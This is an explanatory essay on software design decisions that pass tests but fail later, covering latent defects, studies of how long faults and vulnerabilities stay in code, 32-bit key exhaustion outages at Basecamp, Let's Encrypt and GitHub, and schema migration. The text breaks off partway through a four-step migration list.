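# Software design decisions whose consequences surface late or never in tests

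## Why a design decision can pass every test and fail later

A software design decision is a choice about the structure of a program, such as what form its stored data takes or which part of it checks a user's permissions. Developers make many such choices each week, and most never cause trouble. Some pass every check at first, then cause an outage, a data leak or an expensive rewrite months or years later. Developers rely mainly on automated tests to judge whether a change is safe, but they run those tests when they make the change, long before these problems appear.

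### What a test can detect

A test is a small piece of code that runs part of a program and compares the output with the expected output. *Testing Overview*, Bender's chapter in a book on software engineering at Google, gives a simple example in which a calculator subtracts 5 from 2 and the test passes if the answer is −3. A test suite is the set of automated tests that developers run on a program before they accept a change. A large product's suite can contain tens of thousands of tests.

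Test suites do a lot of good. At one point in 2005, more than 80% of the releases of Google's web server, the program that answers search queries, contained bugs that affected users and forced the team to undo the release. The technical lead then required tests with every change. Within a year the number of emergency releases fell by half, even though developers were making more changes than ever. Bender credits the tests, and the timing makes that easy to believe, although there was no comparison team.

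Each test runs the program on inputs that somebody chose, in one environment, at one time. A consequence of a design decision goes undetected if the condition that triggers it is absent from that run, or if nobody wrote down the correct result.

A less obvious problem is that a test may lack a correct expected result. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on automated testing, calls the part of a test that decides whether the output is correct the "oracle", and treats it as the difficult part. Its example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The function returns "false" for 1900, and to confirm that this is right, the oracle needs the rule that century years are not leap years unless they divide by 400. A developer who doesn't know that rule will write code that returns "true" for 1900 and, quite possibly, a test that expects "true", which the code will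 pass.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra held that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception. If a function has a finite set of inputs, trying them all proves it correct. But this is rarely practical. A calculator that subtracts one 32-bit number from another has 2<sup>64</sup> possible pairs of inputs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. Even then, the tests would cover only the inputs, and programs also fail because of how full the database is or what else is running.

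In *Larger Testing*, from the same Google book, Graves lists what small tests miss: heavy traffic, faulty configuration files, the real behaviour of outside services that the test replaces with stand-ins, and anything the engineer writing the test did not anticipate. Larger tests, which run whole systems in conditions similar to real use, catch some of these problems. But they are slower and less reliable, and realistic traffic is hard to produce before launch. Graves names configuration changes as the leading cause of Google's major outages, and small tests alone cannot check whether a program works with its live configuration.

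### Latent defects and triggers

A latent defect is a fault already present in the software whose trigger has not yet occurred. The trigger is the condition that turns a harmless-looking decision into a failure, such as a row count, a rare timing, an attacker or a new requirement. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, calls a fault "dormant" until some input activates it. The paper also says that most of the development faults that remain in large, complex software depend on intricate and rare combinations of circumstances. This is to be expected, since testing removes the faults that are easy to set off.

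Willison (2025) quotes Google's incident report on a June 2025 failure that illustrates this mechanism. On May 29, Google added a feature to Service Control, a system that checks incoming requests against policies such as usage quotas. Engineers released it region by region, a standard precaution for catching a fault in one place before it spreads. But the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the release. On June 12, someone made such a change with a policy that contained blank fields. Google's database copied the policy around the world within seconds, and the code that read the blanks crashed repeatedly in every region. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* describes tens of thousands of outage reports, for services including Spotify and Discord.

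The staged release guarded against bad code but gave no protection here, because the trigger arrived as data. Feedback delay is the time between a design decision and the first failure or cost that someone can observe and trace to it. The definition includes tracing because people can't learn from a symptom they don't connect with its cause. Here the delay was 14 days, counting from May 29, which is short compared with the measured delays.

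### Slips, decisions and rising costs

The Google outage had at least two causes. One was code that crashed on a blank field, which was presumably a mistake. Another was the design decision to copy policy data to every region within seconds, which Google made because it manages quotas globally.

Avižienis and colleagues make a similar distinction between mistakes, which developers make unknowingly, and bad decisions, which are intended actions that turn out to be wrong. They attribute most bad decisions to trade-offs made for speed, ease of use or money, and observe that people often recognise them as faults only after a failure. "Bad" seems harsh for some of these decisions, since a choice that is right for a small company can become wrong as the company grows.

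Tests are far better at catching slips than poor design decisions. A slip makes the code differ from what its author meant, so a test that records the author's intent will expose it. Code that follows a poor design decision does exactly what its author meant, and the expected test results usually come from the same person with the same assumptions, so the tests pass even if the decision is wrong. A system can satisfy its written specification completely and still fail its users because the specification was inadequate.

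Some design decisions never make the program fail but make each change harder than the last. *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), a memo from the consultancy Thoughtworks, sorts the missteps of AI coding tools by how long a team takes to notice them. Teams immediately notice code that does not run. They take longest, weeks or months, to notice code that works but is hard to modify, such as a second copy of a screen component that a tool built because it failed to detect the first. The memo records one experienced developer's observations of the tools of early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how often these missteps happen now, but the ordering by delay does not depend on the tools. A duplicated component causes no breakdown that a test could catch, but somebody eventually spends two days on a change that should have taken one, and may not work out why.

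Writing tests gives some early warning of this second kind of problem. Bender notes that code that is hard to test often has too many responsibilities or awkward connections to other code. Writing tests gives no such warning when a clean, easily tested design rests on an assumption about the future.

### A web shop with three latent defects

Suppose the developers of a small web shop make three choices in their first week. They store order numbers in a 32-bit database column. *Numeric Types*, in the PostgreSQL database manual, lists this size as the typical choice for whole numbers, with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. The developers also let other companies' programs, such as a courier's, look up orders by number through the shop's public interface. Finally, they check who owns an order only in the browser, so the web page shows customers their own orders, but the server returns any order whose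 number it receives.

The tests place an order, fetch it by its number, and confirm that a customer's page lists that customer's orders and no others. They all pass, and will keep passing for years, because the test database starts nearly empty on every run and the simulated customer does only what the page offers.

Meanwhile, lock-in grows, meaning that more data, code or outside users come to depend on the decision and make it harder to reverse. The shop accumulates orders, and couriers and accountants write programs that copy its order numbers into their own 32-bit columns. The shop's developers cannot see or edit those programs.

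The column fails at order number 2,147,483,648, and whether a business ever reaches that number depends on its order volume. At a thousand orders a day the numbers last almost 5,900 years, and the choice was sound. At a million a day they last just under six. The database then rejects the new order, checkout stops, and the staff know within minutes. Bytebase's *22003 numeric value out of range*, a guide to the resulting error message, includes exhausted keys among its causes. A test of a few lines that set the counter just below the limit would have revealed the problem in the first week, but somebody had to think of writing it.

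The natural repair is to widen the column to 64 bits. The second choice then causes trouble, because the courier's program now receives a number too large for its own column. Real companies have had to manage this problem. ShipStation, which makes shipping software for online sellers, warned customers before such a change to inspect their own code and database columns, and told them that it could not help with the modifications. Shopify's *Shop IDs now exceed 32-bit integer values* (2018) told the makers of outside apps that they too must handle the larger numbers, five years after Shopify had begun widening its own columns. Both companies planned their changes, so a late consequence need not end in an outage if someone looks ahead, though the outside developers still had work to do.

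A person triggers the failure of the browser-only check. Someone signs in, requests their own order, 5001, and then edits the request to say 5002. MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, calls reliance on checks in the user's own software "a fundamental design flaw", since an attacker can alter or remove them. Nothing crashes. The server returns a valid order, as designed, and the shop may learn of the leak much later, from a customer or a journalist, or never. The column's failure is observed minutes after its trigger, but this one could take years to be noticed.

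Y-Security's *02 API Broken Object Level Authorization* (2026), a guide for security testers, describes the missing test, in which a tester creates a purchase order with one account and tries to open it with another. The shop's suite lacked this test because nobody had written down that the server must refuse the second account. MITRE recommends repeating the check on the server, which may take an afternoon but doesn't undo the exposure of orders that strangers have already read. MITRE also suggests that human-led testing may find such weaknesses better than strictly automated methods, especially when they involve design and business rules.

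### Six kinds of decision

Six kinds of design decision can pass every test and fail later. A data schema, the declared structure of stored data, suits the data its designers expected and can fail when the data grow or change. A public interface is the part of a program that other people's programs call, and those programs may break when it changes. Concurrency decisions govern operations that run at the same time, and a bad one may do harm only when those operations happen in a particular order, as when two customers buy the last item in stock at the same instant. A security boundary is where a program decides what a user or component may see or do, and a gap in it can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. Scaling decisions, such as loading a customer's entire order history on each visit, take little time or memory until the history is long. A dependency is outside software that a program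 needs to run, and it can change or disappear even when the program itself stays the same.

### The loop of a coding agent

AI models now make many of these decisions. A coding agent is an AI model that edits files, runs commands and reads the results in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this loop works in OpenAI's agent Codex. The model receives the user's request and some instructions as text, and responds with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. If it requests a command, the surrounding software runs it, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a final message and control returns to the user.

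In programming work, the most important output is usually the test results. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how widely developers on GitHub use agents, describes an agent that edits code until it compiles and then until the tests pass. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) calls running the tests "the primary feedback channel" for agents that repair programs. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary agent loop ends when the model judges that it has finished or needs more information.

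The loop gets feedback only from what can happen while it runs, but this doesn't prevent a model from anticipating later problems. It may well have learned in training that 32-bit order numbers run out, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a mode in which the agent proposes a plan before it edits anything.

An agent building the web shop might create the column, the interface and the order page, run the tests, see them pass and stop, all within an hour. The database error comes almost six years later, too late for the agent's original loop to learn from it. Somebody may paste the error into a new session, and an agent may then repair the column competently, but that session lacks the earlier conversation unless someone or the agent itself saved notes that carry over. It also starts with six years of lock-in. Anthropic's agent can undo its edits to files, but its checkpoints do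 not cover actions on databases, outside interfaces or live deployments, where much of the lock-in builds up. Human developers move on too, but one who stays has to live with the column and may choose differently next time.

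## How the delay before a failure is measured

Nobody records when a fault enters a program, so researchers work backwards from the repair. Most projects keep their code in a version control system such as git, which stores each change as a dated "commit" with the lines it added and removed. A researcher finds the commit that repaired a fault, traces the earlier commit that introduced it, which is the hard part, and subtracts one date from the other.

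### Tracing a fault to its origin

Git's "git blame" command lists the commit that last changed each line of a file. In 2005 Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller used an older command of this kind to build a procedure now called SZZ, after their initials. For each line that a repair deleted or altered, SZZ finds the commit that last changed it before the repair.

Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, tested six versions of SZZ on the Linux kernel. They checked the results against 76,046 cases in which kernel developers had named the origin of the fault. All six versions had precision and recall between 0.40 and 0.60, meaning that roughly half of the commits they picked out were right and that they missed roughly half of the right ones. More than one repair in six only adds lines, such as a forgotten check, and so leaves no old line to trace. In over 13% of cases,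 the origin and the repair have no file in common. For example, one developer changed a constant that several files used and neglected to update one of them.

Even when a fault can be traced to a line of code, it may look newer than it is. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, points out that git blame treats an edited line as new, even if the edit only renamed a variable. In Gurov's 120 projects, counting moved and rewritten lines as dead cuts the median life of a line from 3.0 years to 1.3.

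In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues worked out the earliest and latest plausible dates of origin for each vulnerability (a fault that an attacker could exploit). The two dates agreed for only 38% of vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD and 44% in the browser Firefox. In one case, the repair deleted a 64-line function in which 63 lines dated from release 6.2 and one from release 4.5.

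In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues estimate when a vulnerability was introduced without identifying the exact commit responsible. They trace the lines a repair removed and the lines around it, then average the dates of all the commits they find, weighting each by how often it appears. If three traces lead to January 2015 and one to January 2019, the estimate is January 2016. They checked the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins developers and researchers had already established. It overestimated the vulnerabilities' lifetimes by an average of 117 days, against a true mean of 1,248 days. Individual estimates were often wrong by years, but the errors largely cancel when averaged, and the margin of error for the average of 100 vulnerabilities is about 176 days.

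### How long vulnerabilities last

Alexopoulos and colleagues assembled 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++, and obtained lifetimes for 5,436 of them. The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, or about four years, and the median was just under three years. The mean varied greatly between projects. It was about two years in Chromium, the code underlying Google's browser, and about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

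The lifetimes closely follow an exponential distribution up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98% of them. On that curve, the share of vulnerabilities still in the code after t days is e<sup>−t/1501</sup>, or 78% after one year, 30% after five and 9% after ten. These shares include only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found and repaired. The raw data agree well with the curve for long lifetimes, with a tenth of the vulnerabilities lasting more than 3,520 days, or 9.6 years.

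An exponential distribution implies a constant rate of discovery. About 22% of the vulnerabilities that have survived five years will be found in the sixth, the same share as in the first. Five years without a discovery make it less likely that a piece of code contains a vulnerability, but if one remains, the expected wait until it is found is no shorter than it was at the start.

Ordinary bugs show a different pattern from vulnerabilities. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) reports that developers fixed many bugs within days, and that an exponential curve underestimates the number that lasted longest. Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025), a blog analysis based on a log of 90,760 kernel fixes, found that on average 42% of the fixes made after a kernel release came within its first 200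 days. After that, the running total grew roughly as the cube root of time, so it doubled only when the elapsed time had grown about eightfold. A mixture of faults that are easy and hard to encounter would produce this pattern, because users meet the easy ones first. Vulnerabilities may lack the early burst simply because those caught before a release seldom enter the public CVE catalogue, from which Alexopoulos and colleagues drew their sample.

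### Why studies of one kernel disagree

Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, avoided the tracing problem by relying on the developers' own labels. When kernel developers repair a fault, they can add a "Fixes:" tag that identifies the commit that introduced it. Qu collected 125,183 pairs of introducing and fixing commits from 20 years of kernel history. The faults had a mean lifetime of 2.1 years and a median of 0.7 years; 57% lasted less than a year, and 13.5% lasted five years or more.

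Alexopoulos and colleagues had found a mean of 4.7 years for the same kernel, more than twice as long. Most of the gap probably comes from what each study counts. Qu's sample includes every tagged repair, even repairs of faults that never reached users. Corbet (2022), in *Bugs and fixes in the kernel history*, counted 2,784 tagged commits in one kernel release, and about a quarter of them repaired faults introduced during the same development cycle. Such faults last only weeks, which lowers the average.

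In *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) measured how long repairs for 6,464 kernel vulnerabilities took to reach the older kernel versions that developers still maintain for users who do not upgrade. The median was 5.4 years. They counted each vulnerability once for every such version that contained it, so old faults, which tend to be in several versions, have more weight. Qu's average probably understates the delay for a fault that has passed its tests and gone into general use, and this median probably overstates it.

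### Whether race conditions hide longer

Race conditions, which appear only when concurrent operations happen in a particular order, lasted longest of any type in Qu's data, with a mean of 5.1 years and a median of 2.6. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant effect of fault type within a project. Concurrency faults had the highest mean in their Linux sample, at 1,905 days against 1,733 overall, but chance would produce differences between types at least as large as those in the sample about half the time (p = 0.525). In Chromium, concurrency faults had the lowest mean. When the researchers pooled all 11 projects, type appeared to matter, but only because projects with long-lived vulnerabilities also had a different mix of types.

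Dating errors are unlikely to explain the disagreement over Linux, because Alexopoulos and colleagues had established origins for 885 of their 1,473 Linux vulnerabilities. The comparison groups differ more, since Qu's average for all bugs includes many trivial ones that developers fixed quickly. The gap is smaller when vulnerabilities are compared with the bugs that most resemble them. Use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory it has already released, lasted 3.2 years on average.

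The studies also classify faults differently. Qu sorted them by keywords in the description of the repair, and a follow-up, *Who Writes the Bugs?* (Qu, 2026), reports that about 68,000, more than half, were left without a type. A developer may repair a race without calling it one, and some repairs of a "possible race" address failures that nobody has seen. Alexopoulos and colleagues used the categories in a public database and placed improper locking, a common cause of races, under memory and resource management.

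The mixture they found across projects may also recur inside the kernel. Mean lifetimes in Qu's data range from 1.1 years in one part of the kernel to 4.2 years in another, and Qu does not compare fault types within each part. If races are common in parts where all faults last long, they will look harder to find than they are.

Race conditions probably outlast the average kernel bug, since they appear only under rare timing. It is still unclear whether they outlast other vulnerabilities, because a sample of 1,473 spread over six types could easily miss a moderate difference.

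### Faults missing from the data

These lifetimes all come from faults that somebody found. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) give an idea in *PROBE* of how many others there are. They collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 open-source projects at the start of 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. From the pace of those fixes, they estimate that maintainers will have fixed between 7,200 and 9,400 such bugs within ten years.

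They also had AI agents search the same code. A panel of AI models judged 85% of a sample of the agents' findings to be real bugs, and a human grader mostly agreed. At the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the real bugs the agents reported would remain unrepaired for at least a decade. Many of these bugs may never hurt anyone, but an average based only on repaired faults leaves them out and so understates how long faults in general stay in the code.

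This selection also makes trends hard to interpret. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of vulnerabilities at repair rose by about 43 days a year. Developers might be clearing a backlog of old faults, or they might be adding new ones as fast as ever while the code ages. The researchers favour the second explanation because the distribution of ages stayed exponential. Better detection could also raise the average for a while, which may happen now that AI models are finding old vulnerabilities.

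Recent faults also bias the measurement, because a fault introduced in 2022 cannot yet have lasted ten years. Statisticians call an observation "censored" when the data end before the event occurs. Gurov describes the standard remedy for lines of code, which is to count a line still in place at the end of the data as having survived at least that long. Leaving such lines out would have discarded three-quarters of Gurov's data. The remedy does not work for undiscovered faults, because researchers do not know they exist.

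Suppose that 100 faults in each year's code will eventually surface, 40 in the first year, 20 in the next three years and 40 after that. A researcher who waits until all 100 have surfaced finds that 40% did so in the first year. One who looks after four years knows of only 60 faults, 40 of which surfaced in the first year, and reports 67%. Detection therefore seems to have improved in more recent code, although it has not changed.

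Tagged commits are a selective sample of fixes. Qu estimates that only 28% of the kernel commits that mention a fix carry a proper "Fixes:" tag, and suspects that the tagged faults are more serious than the rest. Some tagged commits do not fix a fault at all. In a comment on Corbet's article, one kernel developer admits to tagging even spelling corrections.

Because recent faults have had less time to surface, Qu compares the share found within one year. It rises from 0% for faults introduced in 2010 to 69% for those introduced in 2022, which Qu calls "real progress". The 0% merely reflects when tagging began. According to Corbet, the tag first appeared in its current form in October 2013, and LWN's *Bugs fixed and introduced in each kernel release* lists no tagged repairs in any earlier release. Keller (2014) added the tag to the kernel's guide for contributors, *Documentation/SubmittingPatches*,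 the following year. If a fault introduced in 2010 was repaired in 2011, the repair had no such tag and could not enter Qu's data. The same gap inflates the mean lifetime of the 2010 faults, which Qu gives as 9.9 years.

The later figures are less distorted, but they are biased in the same direction. Qu reports 31% for faults introduced in 2014, when tagging was still rare. Lyu and colleagues report that tagged commits rose from fewer than 200 in 2013 to between 11,000 and 13,000 a year from 2019. Many quick repairs of the 2014 faults therefore went untagged, while repairs made years later were more likely to be tagged. The 2022 figure is distorted in the same way as the invented example, because faults that will be found late are not yet in the data. Kernel developers have gained better testing tools since 2014 and may well find faults sooner, but we cannot tell from these percentages how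 much sooner.

### Faults as a proxy for decisions

These studies date faults, which are only a proxy for design decisions. Most of the faults look like slips rather than design decisions. In Przymus and colleagues' data, half of the commits that repaired a kernel vulnerability added at most four lines, and nearly all changed a single file. Few design decisions can be reversed with such small changes. The web shop's browser-only check could appear in such data as a vulnerability, but a clumsy structure that only slows later changes would not.

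The date of the commit that introduced a fault may also be a poor guide to when developers made the decision behind it. Przymus and colleagues inspected 23 large commits that had introduced vulnerabilities and found that most added a complete feature or reorganised existing code. One added an entire file system of more than 24,000 lines. Maintainers often combine many small patches into one commit before accepting it, so the decision may be months older than the recorded date.

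The end date is also inexact. Feedback delay ends when somebody can observe a failure or cost and trace it to the decision, but these studies measure until the repair. If a user reported the failure long before the repair, the measured time is too long. If a developer spotted the fault by reading the code, no failure had occurred yet, and the delay would have been longer without that developer. The figures show that faults can stay for years in heavily used software that experts constantly examine, but none of the studies measures the average delay for a design decision.

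### Chance, thresholds and outside events

An average also mixes faults that are waiting for quite different triggers. Some wait for chance. Let p be the probability that a fault causes a failure in any one run of the program. The program gets through a single run unharmed with probability 1 − p, and through n independent runs with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

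1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If p is one in a million, Qu's rough figure for the timing that a race condition might need, a thousand test runs have a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. If users run the program a million times a day, they have a 63% chance of meeting the failure within a day. Developers who ran the test a thousand times a day would need almost two years for an even chance of seeing it, while the users would need about 17 hours. The delay depends on how heavily people use the program as well as on the fault.

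The formula makes testing look more effective than it is, because it assumes that each run is an independent random sample. Tests usually repeat the same inputs on the same lightly loaded machine, where the timing that triggers the failure may be impossible. The October 2025 Amazon Web Services outage began with this kind of unlucky timing in a system that had long run normally.

In one of Qu's cases, a bug lasted 19 years. In August 2006 a developer repaired a deadlock in the kernel code that tracks network connections. The repair caused the kernel to sometimes count a reference to a connection twice but release it only once. The connection then stayed in memory forever, and a later clean-up could wait for it indefinitely. The developer who fixed this in August 2025 could reproduce it by running one of the kernel's tests in a loop for about 20 minutes, so a single run would probably have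 passed.

With a constant p and steady use, the waiting time for one fault follows an exponential curve, since (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> is very close to e<sup>−pn</sup> when p is small. But the vulnerabilities in the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues must differ in p, and a mixture of different values gives a longer tail than a single exponential, as in the data on ordinary bugs. Other causes can also produce a similar curve, so the shape alone does not identify the trigger or show that these vulnerabilities all surfaced by chance.

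Other faults cause failures only past a threshold. The web shop's 32-bit column for order numbers works up to order 2,147,483,647 and fails on the next one. Repeating a test a million times will not reveal the fault if the test database starts almost empty each time, because the probability of failure is zero below the limit.

The delay is the remaining room divided by the rate at which it fills, so developers can estimate it in advance if they know how fast the business will grow. The shop's order numbers would last almost 5,900 years at a constant thousand orders a day, but if that daily rate doubles every year, they run out in the thirteenth year. A developer who calculated only the first figure would have had a good reason to choose the smaller column but would have been wrong to do so.

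A third group of faults waits for an outside event, such as an attack, a new requirement or a change elsewhere in the code. *Latent Mutants* (2025), a study of small artificial faults that a program's existing tests miss, notes that some faults may be detected only when somebody writes a new test or changes the code. Neither the number of runs nor the size of the database predicts when such an event will happen. For example, the web shop's browser-only check could handle a billion requests without a leak before someone sends a dishonest one that makes it fail.

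Developers can stage some outside events, such as an attempt to open another customer's order. An attacker can shorten the wait for a chance failure by repeating a one-in-a-million attempt until it succeeds. New requirements are harder to test in advance. A shop that stores every price in one currency has no fault for a test to find until its owners decide to sell abroad, and nobody has specified the correct result before then.

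## Data schemas: failures that wait for the data to grow or change

If the shop's owners do start selling abroad, the developers can replace the checkout code in a single release, but the orders that the old code wrote will still be in the database with a price and no currency. New code has to handle those rows for as long as the shop keeps them, which may be long after everyone has forgotten the old code.

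Developers can often convert old rows, but conversion only rearranges facts that the database already contains. The missing currency is easy to fill in because the shop only ever had one. But if the shop overwrites each customer's address when they move, and a tax inspector later asks where the goods went in 2023, no program can work out the answer. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) describes a memory system for AI that, when the schema changes, fills in old records where it can and marks the remaining values as unknown.

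*When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (Kalumin and Deshpande, 2026) argues that AI models make the database matter more. Models increasingly write database commands for a single task, and nobody keeps the code afterward, so a rule about valid data can last only if it is in the database itself.

### Keys that run out

Schema decisions that look harmless at first include choosing the size of a key, omitting a rule against duplicates, storing times without a time zone, and storing money as binary fractions. Key size has caused several well-documented outages.

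A key is the value, usually a number, that identifies a row. The web shop's 32-bit order numbers are keys, and they stop at 2,147,483,647 because one bit holds the sign. Databases normally assign these numbers in increasing order and do not reuse those of deleted rows, so a table can run out of keys while holding far fewer rows than that.

Suppose that a table gains 100,000 rows a day. At a constant rate the keys last about 21,475 days, or 59 years. If the rate instead grows smoothly and doubles every year, the number of keys used after t years is

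36.5 million × (2<sup>t</sup> − 1) / ln 2,

where 36.5 million is a year's worth of rows at the starting rate. This reaches the limit when 2<sup>t</sup> is about 41.8, which gives 5.4 years.

A year before it fails, the table is only about half full. Anyone who checks it then will see that the first half took more than four years to fill and may expect the second half to take as long.

A 64-bit column goes up to 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, enough for 25 million years at a billion rows a day. It takes eight bytes per number instead of four. The difference is negligible on the first day and grows to about 8.6 gigabytes for a table that has used every 32-bit key and deleted nothing, plus extra space wherever the database holds a copy of the number.

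### The Basecamp outage of November 2018

Basecamp 3, a web application for managing projects, added a row to its events table for almost everything users did, such as posting a message or updating a to-do list. On 8 November 2018, the table ran out of 32-bit keys, and for almost five hours customers could read their messages and files but could not add or change anything.

The company's accounts give different dates for the outage. The postmortem by Basecamp (2018) gives "Thursday, November 9th", but that Thursday was the 8th. The timeline Basecamp kept during the outage has the right date, as does *Big Integer*, a 37signals podcast episode in which staff describe the day.

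The staff found the cause in eight minutes. By 7:52 they had tested a fix, switching to 64-bit keys, on a separate test database. They expected the change to the real table to take an hour and forty minutes, but it took about three hours.

They made the change on a replica, a second copy of the database that follows the main one, and planned to swap the two. But at first the replica could not apply the updates the main database had received in the meantime. According to 37signals, the choice seemed to be between shutting Basecamp down completely and losing two to three hours of customers' data. Then the staff found a setting that let the replica catch up. They checked all eight databases and reopened shortly after noon, but the returning traffic overwhelmed a caching server and took the site down for another eight minutes. The support team received 1,800 emails, almost as many as in a normal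 week.

Basecamp called the outage avoidable. The company had built its product on Ruby on Rails, a programming framework created by its chief technology officer, David Heinemeier Hansson. Rails had made 64-bit keys the default in 2017, but the change did not widen the columns of existing tables. Developers were already working on the events table in the days before the outage, but they had misjudged how fast the remaining keys were being used up, which is easy to do when growth is accelerating.

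### The same fault at Let's Encrypt and GitHub

Let's Encrypt issues free certificates that many websites use to prove their identity to browsers. On 17 November 2019 it could not issue any for about five and a half hours, because a table had run out of 32-bit keys. According to Let's Encrypt's *2019.11.17 Autoincrement maxed out* (2019), alarms went off within four minutes, but the staff needed four hours to find the cause. The error message included the name of a column, "id", but not the name of its table. The staff checked the main certificates table, found nothing wrong with its key type, and began to fear that the database was corrupt. A colleague who joined later noticed that every new certificate also added a row to a secondary table with smaller keys. Converting that table might have taken days, so they renamed it and created an empty one with 64-bit keys, which would have been harder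 to do with the main table.

GitHub (2020), a code-hosting service, reports a failure that lasted 2 hours 24 minutes on 5 May 2020, when key numbers in a shared table passed the same limit. Its monitoring warned when a table had used 70% of its key range. A foreign key is a column that refers to a row in another table by holding a copy of that row's key, such as the customer number on an order. After the failure, GitHub added an automated check for foreign keys narrower than the keys they refer to.

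A year later a foreign key overflowed anyway. GitHub (2021) reported that the incident lasted 9 hours 48 minutes and that the company already had alarms and code checks against such overflows. The fault returned on 6 May 2026. GitHub had widened the key of its main table of review discussions, but a lookup table still stored the same numbers in 32 bits. Almost every attempt to start a new discussion failed for nearly four hours, and GitHub (2026) has since extended its alarms to lookup tables. GitHub's engineers had known about this kind of fault for six years but lacked a complete list of the places where a key was stored.

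### Duplicates, clock times and money

A uniqueness constraint is a schema rule that makes the database reject a second row with the same value, such as a second account with the same email address. If the web shop's developers leave it out, their code has to check for an existing account before it creates one. The code passes every test in which people register one at a time. A duplicate gets in when two requests for the same address arrive together, or when someone imports a customer list with a program that skips the check.

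Nothing fails at that moment. Months later, a customer signs in and finds half of their orders missing because those orders belong to the second account. The database will reject the constraint until the developers have merged the duplicates, and they may have to ask the customer which of two addresses is current.

Such gaps are common. *On the Quality of Relational Database Schemas in Open-source Software*, a survey of 512 projects, found that most had at least one table with no key or uniqueness constraint to tell its rows apart. The few constraints developers declared exposed latent bugs, so declaring more would probably expose more.

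If a column stores times without a time zone, the failure may first appear on a particular date. British clocks went back from 2 a.m. to 1 a.m. on 25 October 2026, so an order recorded at 01:30 that night could belong to either of two moments an hour apart. A test that runs on any other day passes. The column also causes trouble when the shop moves to a server in another country or gains customers abroad. If one server in a known place wrote all the old rows, the developers can convert nearly all of them. If several servers wrote them and nobody recorded which server wrote which row, the developers can't recover the missing time zones.

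Calculations with money can go wrong because computers usually store fractions as sums of halves, quarters, eighths and so on. Most amounts in pounds and pence can't be stored exactly this way, just as a third can't be written exactly as a decimal. Half of £2.01 is £1.005, which a shop that rounds halves up should charge as £1.01. In the usual 64-bit format, 2.01 is stored as slightly less than 2.01, so half of it is less than 1.005 and the customer pays £1.00. A test with a price of £2.00 or £10.50 would never show the error. Comparisons fail too, because 0.10 plus 0.20 gives 0.30000000000000004, not 0.30.

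From £131,072 upwards, the numbers that the 32-bit version of the format can represent are more than a penny apart, so it stores some totals that differ by a penny as the same number. A small shop might take years to reach such a total.

Storing prices as exact decimals or whole pence is safer. When converting old prices from the 64-bit format, rounding to the nearest penny usually restores them, but it doesn't correct invoices already sent with the wrong total.

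### Why developers rarely change schemas

These decisions are easiest to correct while the tables are small, yet most schemas change little after their first version. Vassiliadis and Karakasidis (2025), in *Time-Related Patterns Of Schema Evolution*, studied 151 open-source projects with more than a year of history. In two thirds of them, the developers avoided changing the schema apart from a short burst around its creation. In 42% of the projects, over 90% of all schema change happened within the first quarter of the project's life. These figures probably understate the tendency, because the dataset used for the study had already excluded 132 projects whose schemas never changed.

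The 42% includes the creation of the first tables, which the researchers count as change. In more than half of the projects, that first version accounted for over 75% of the total change. Developers mostly created the tables and then left them alone, rather than trying several designs early and settling on the best.

Developers may have left the tables alone because application code depends on the schema, and changing the schema would have meant changing the code too. Vassiliadis and Zarras (2017), in *Schema Evolution Survival Guide for Tables*, call this "gravitation to rigidity" and favour it over the explanation that the design was good. Some older evidence, cited by Vassiliadis, Shehaj and colleagues (2023) in *Joint Source and Schema Evolution*, supports them. In a study of a hospital system, adding a table led to 19 changes in the code on average, and deleting one led to almost 60.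 In a survey of 20 database administrators at three large companies, the administrators tried hard not to change the schema even when the business changed. The survey was small, but it asked about motives, which can't be learned from a project's history.

Fear of breaking dependent code is probably not the only reason schemas freeze. If it were, large schemas should change least, since they presumably have the most code depending on them. In the 151 projects, however, the two groups that kept changing their schemas most also started with the largest ones. Many of the frozen schemas may belong to small programs whose needs stayed the same.

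A schema that has not changed for years is not necessarily a good one. Its history omits changes that developers wanted but worked around, for instance by typing a currency code into a free-text notes column. Basecamp's key column would have looked stable until it ran out of values. The projects studied are also all open-source, and Vassiliadis and Zarras warn against extending such results to companies, where the need to convert large amounts of stored data may be another reason to leave a schema alone.

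### Changing a schema while it is in use

A migration is a change to a schema, and to the data already stored under it, while the system stays in use. Changing the schema and the code one after the other fails in either order. The engineer Thomas Limoncelli, quoted by Vassiliadis and colleagues, explains that changing the schema first breaks the running copies of the program, while changing the program first leaves new copies unable to start because the schema is still the old one.

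Developers get round this by keeping both forms for a while. To widen its order numbers, the web shop would take four steps:

1. Add a 64-bit column beside the old one, which existing code ignores, and release code that writes each new order number to both.
2. Copy the old numbers into the new column in small batches, and check that the two columns agree.
3. Switch the code that reads order numbers to the new column.
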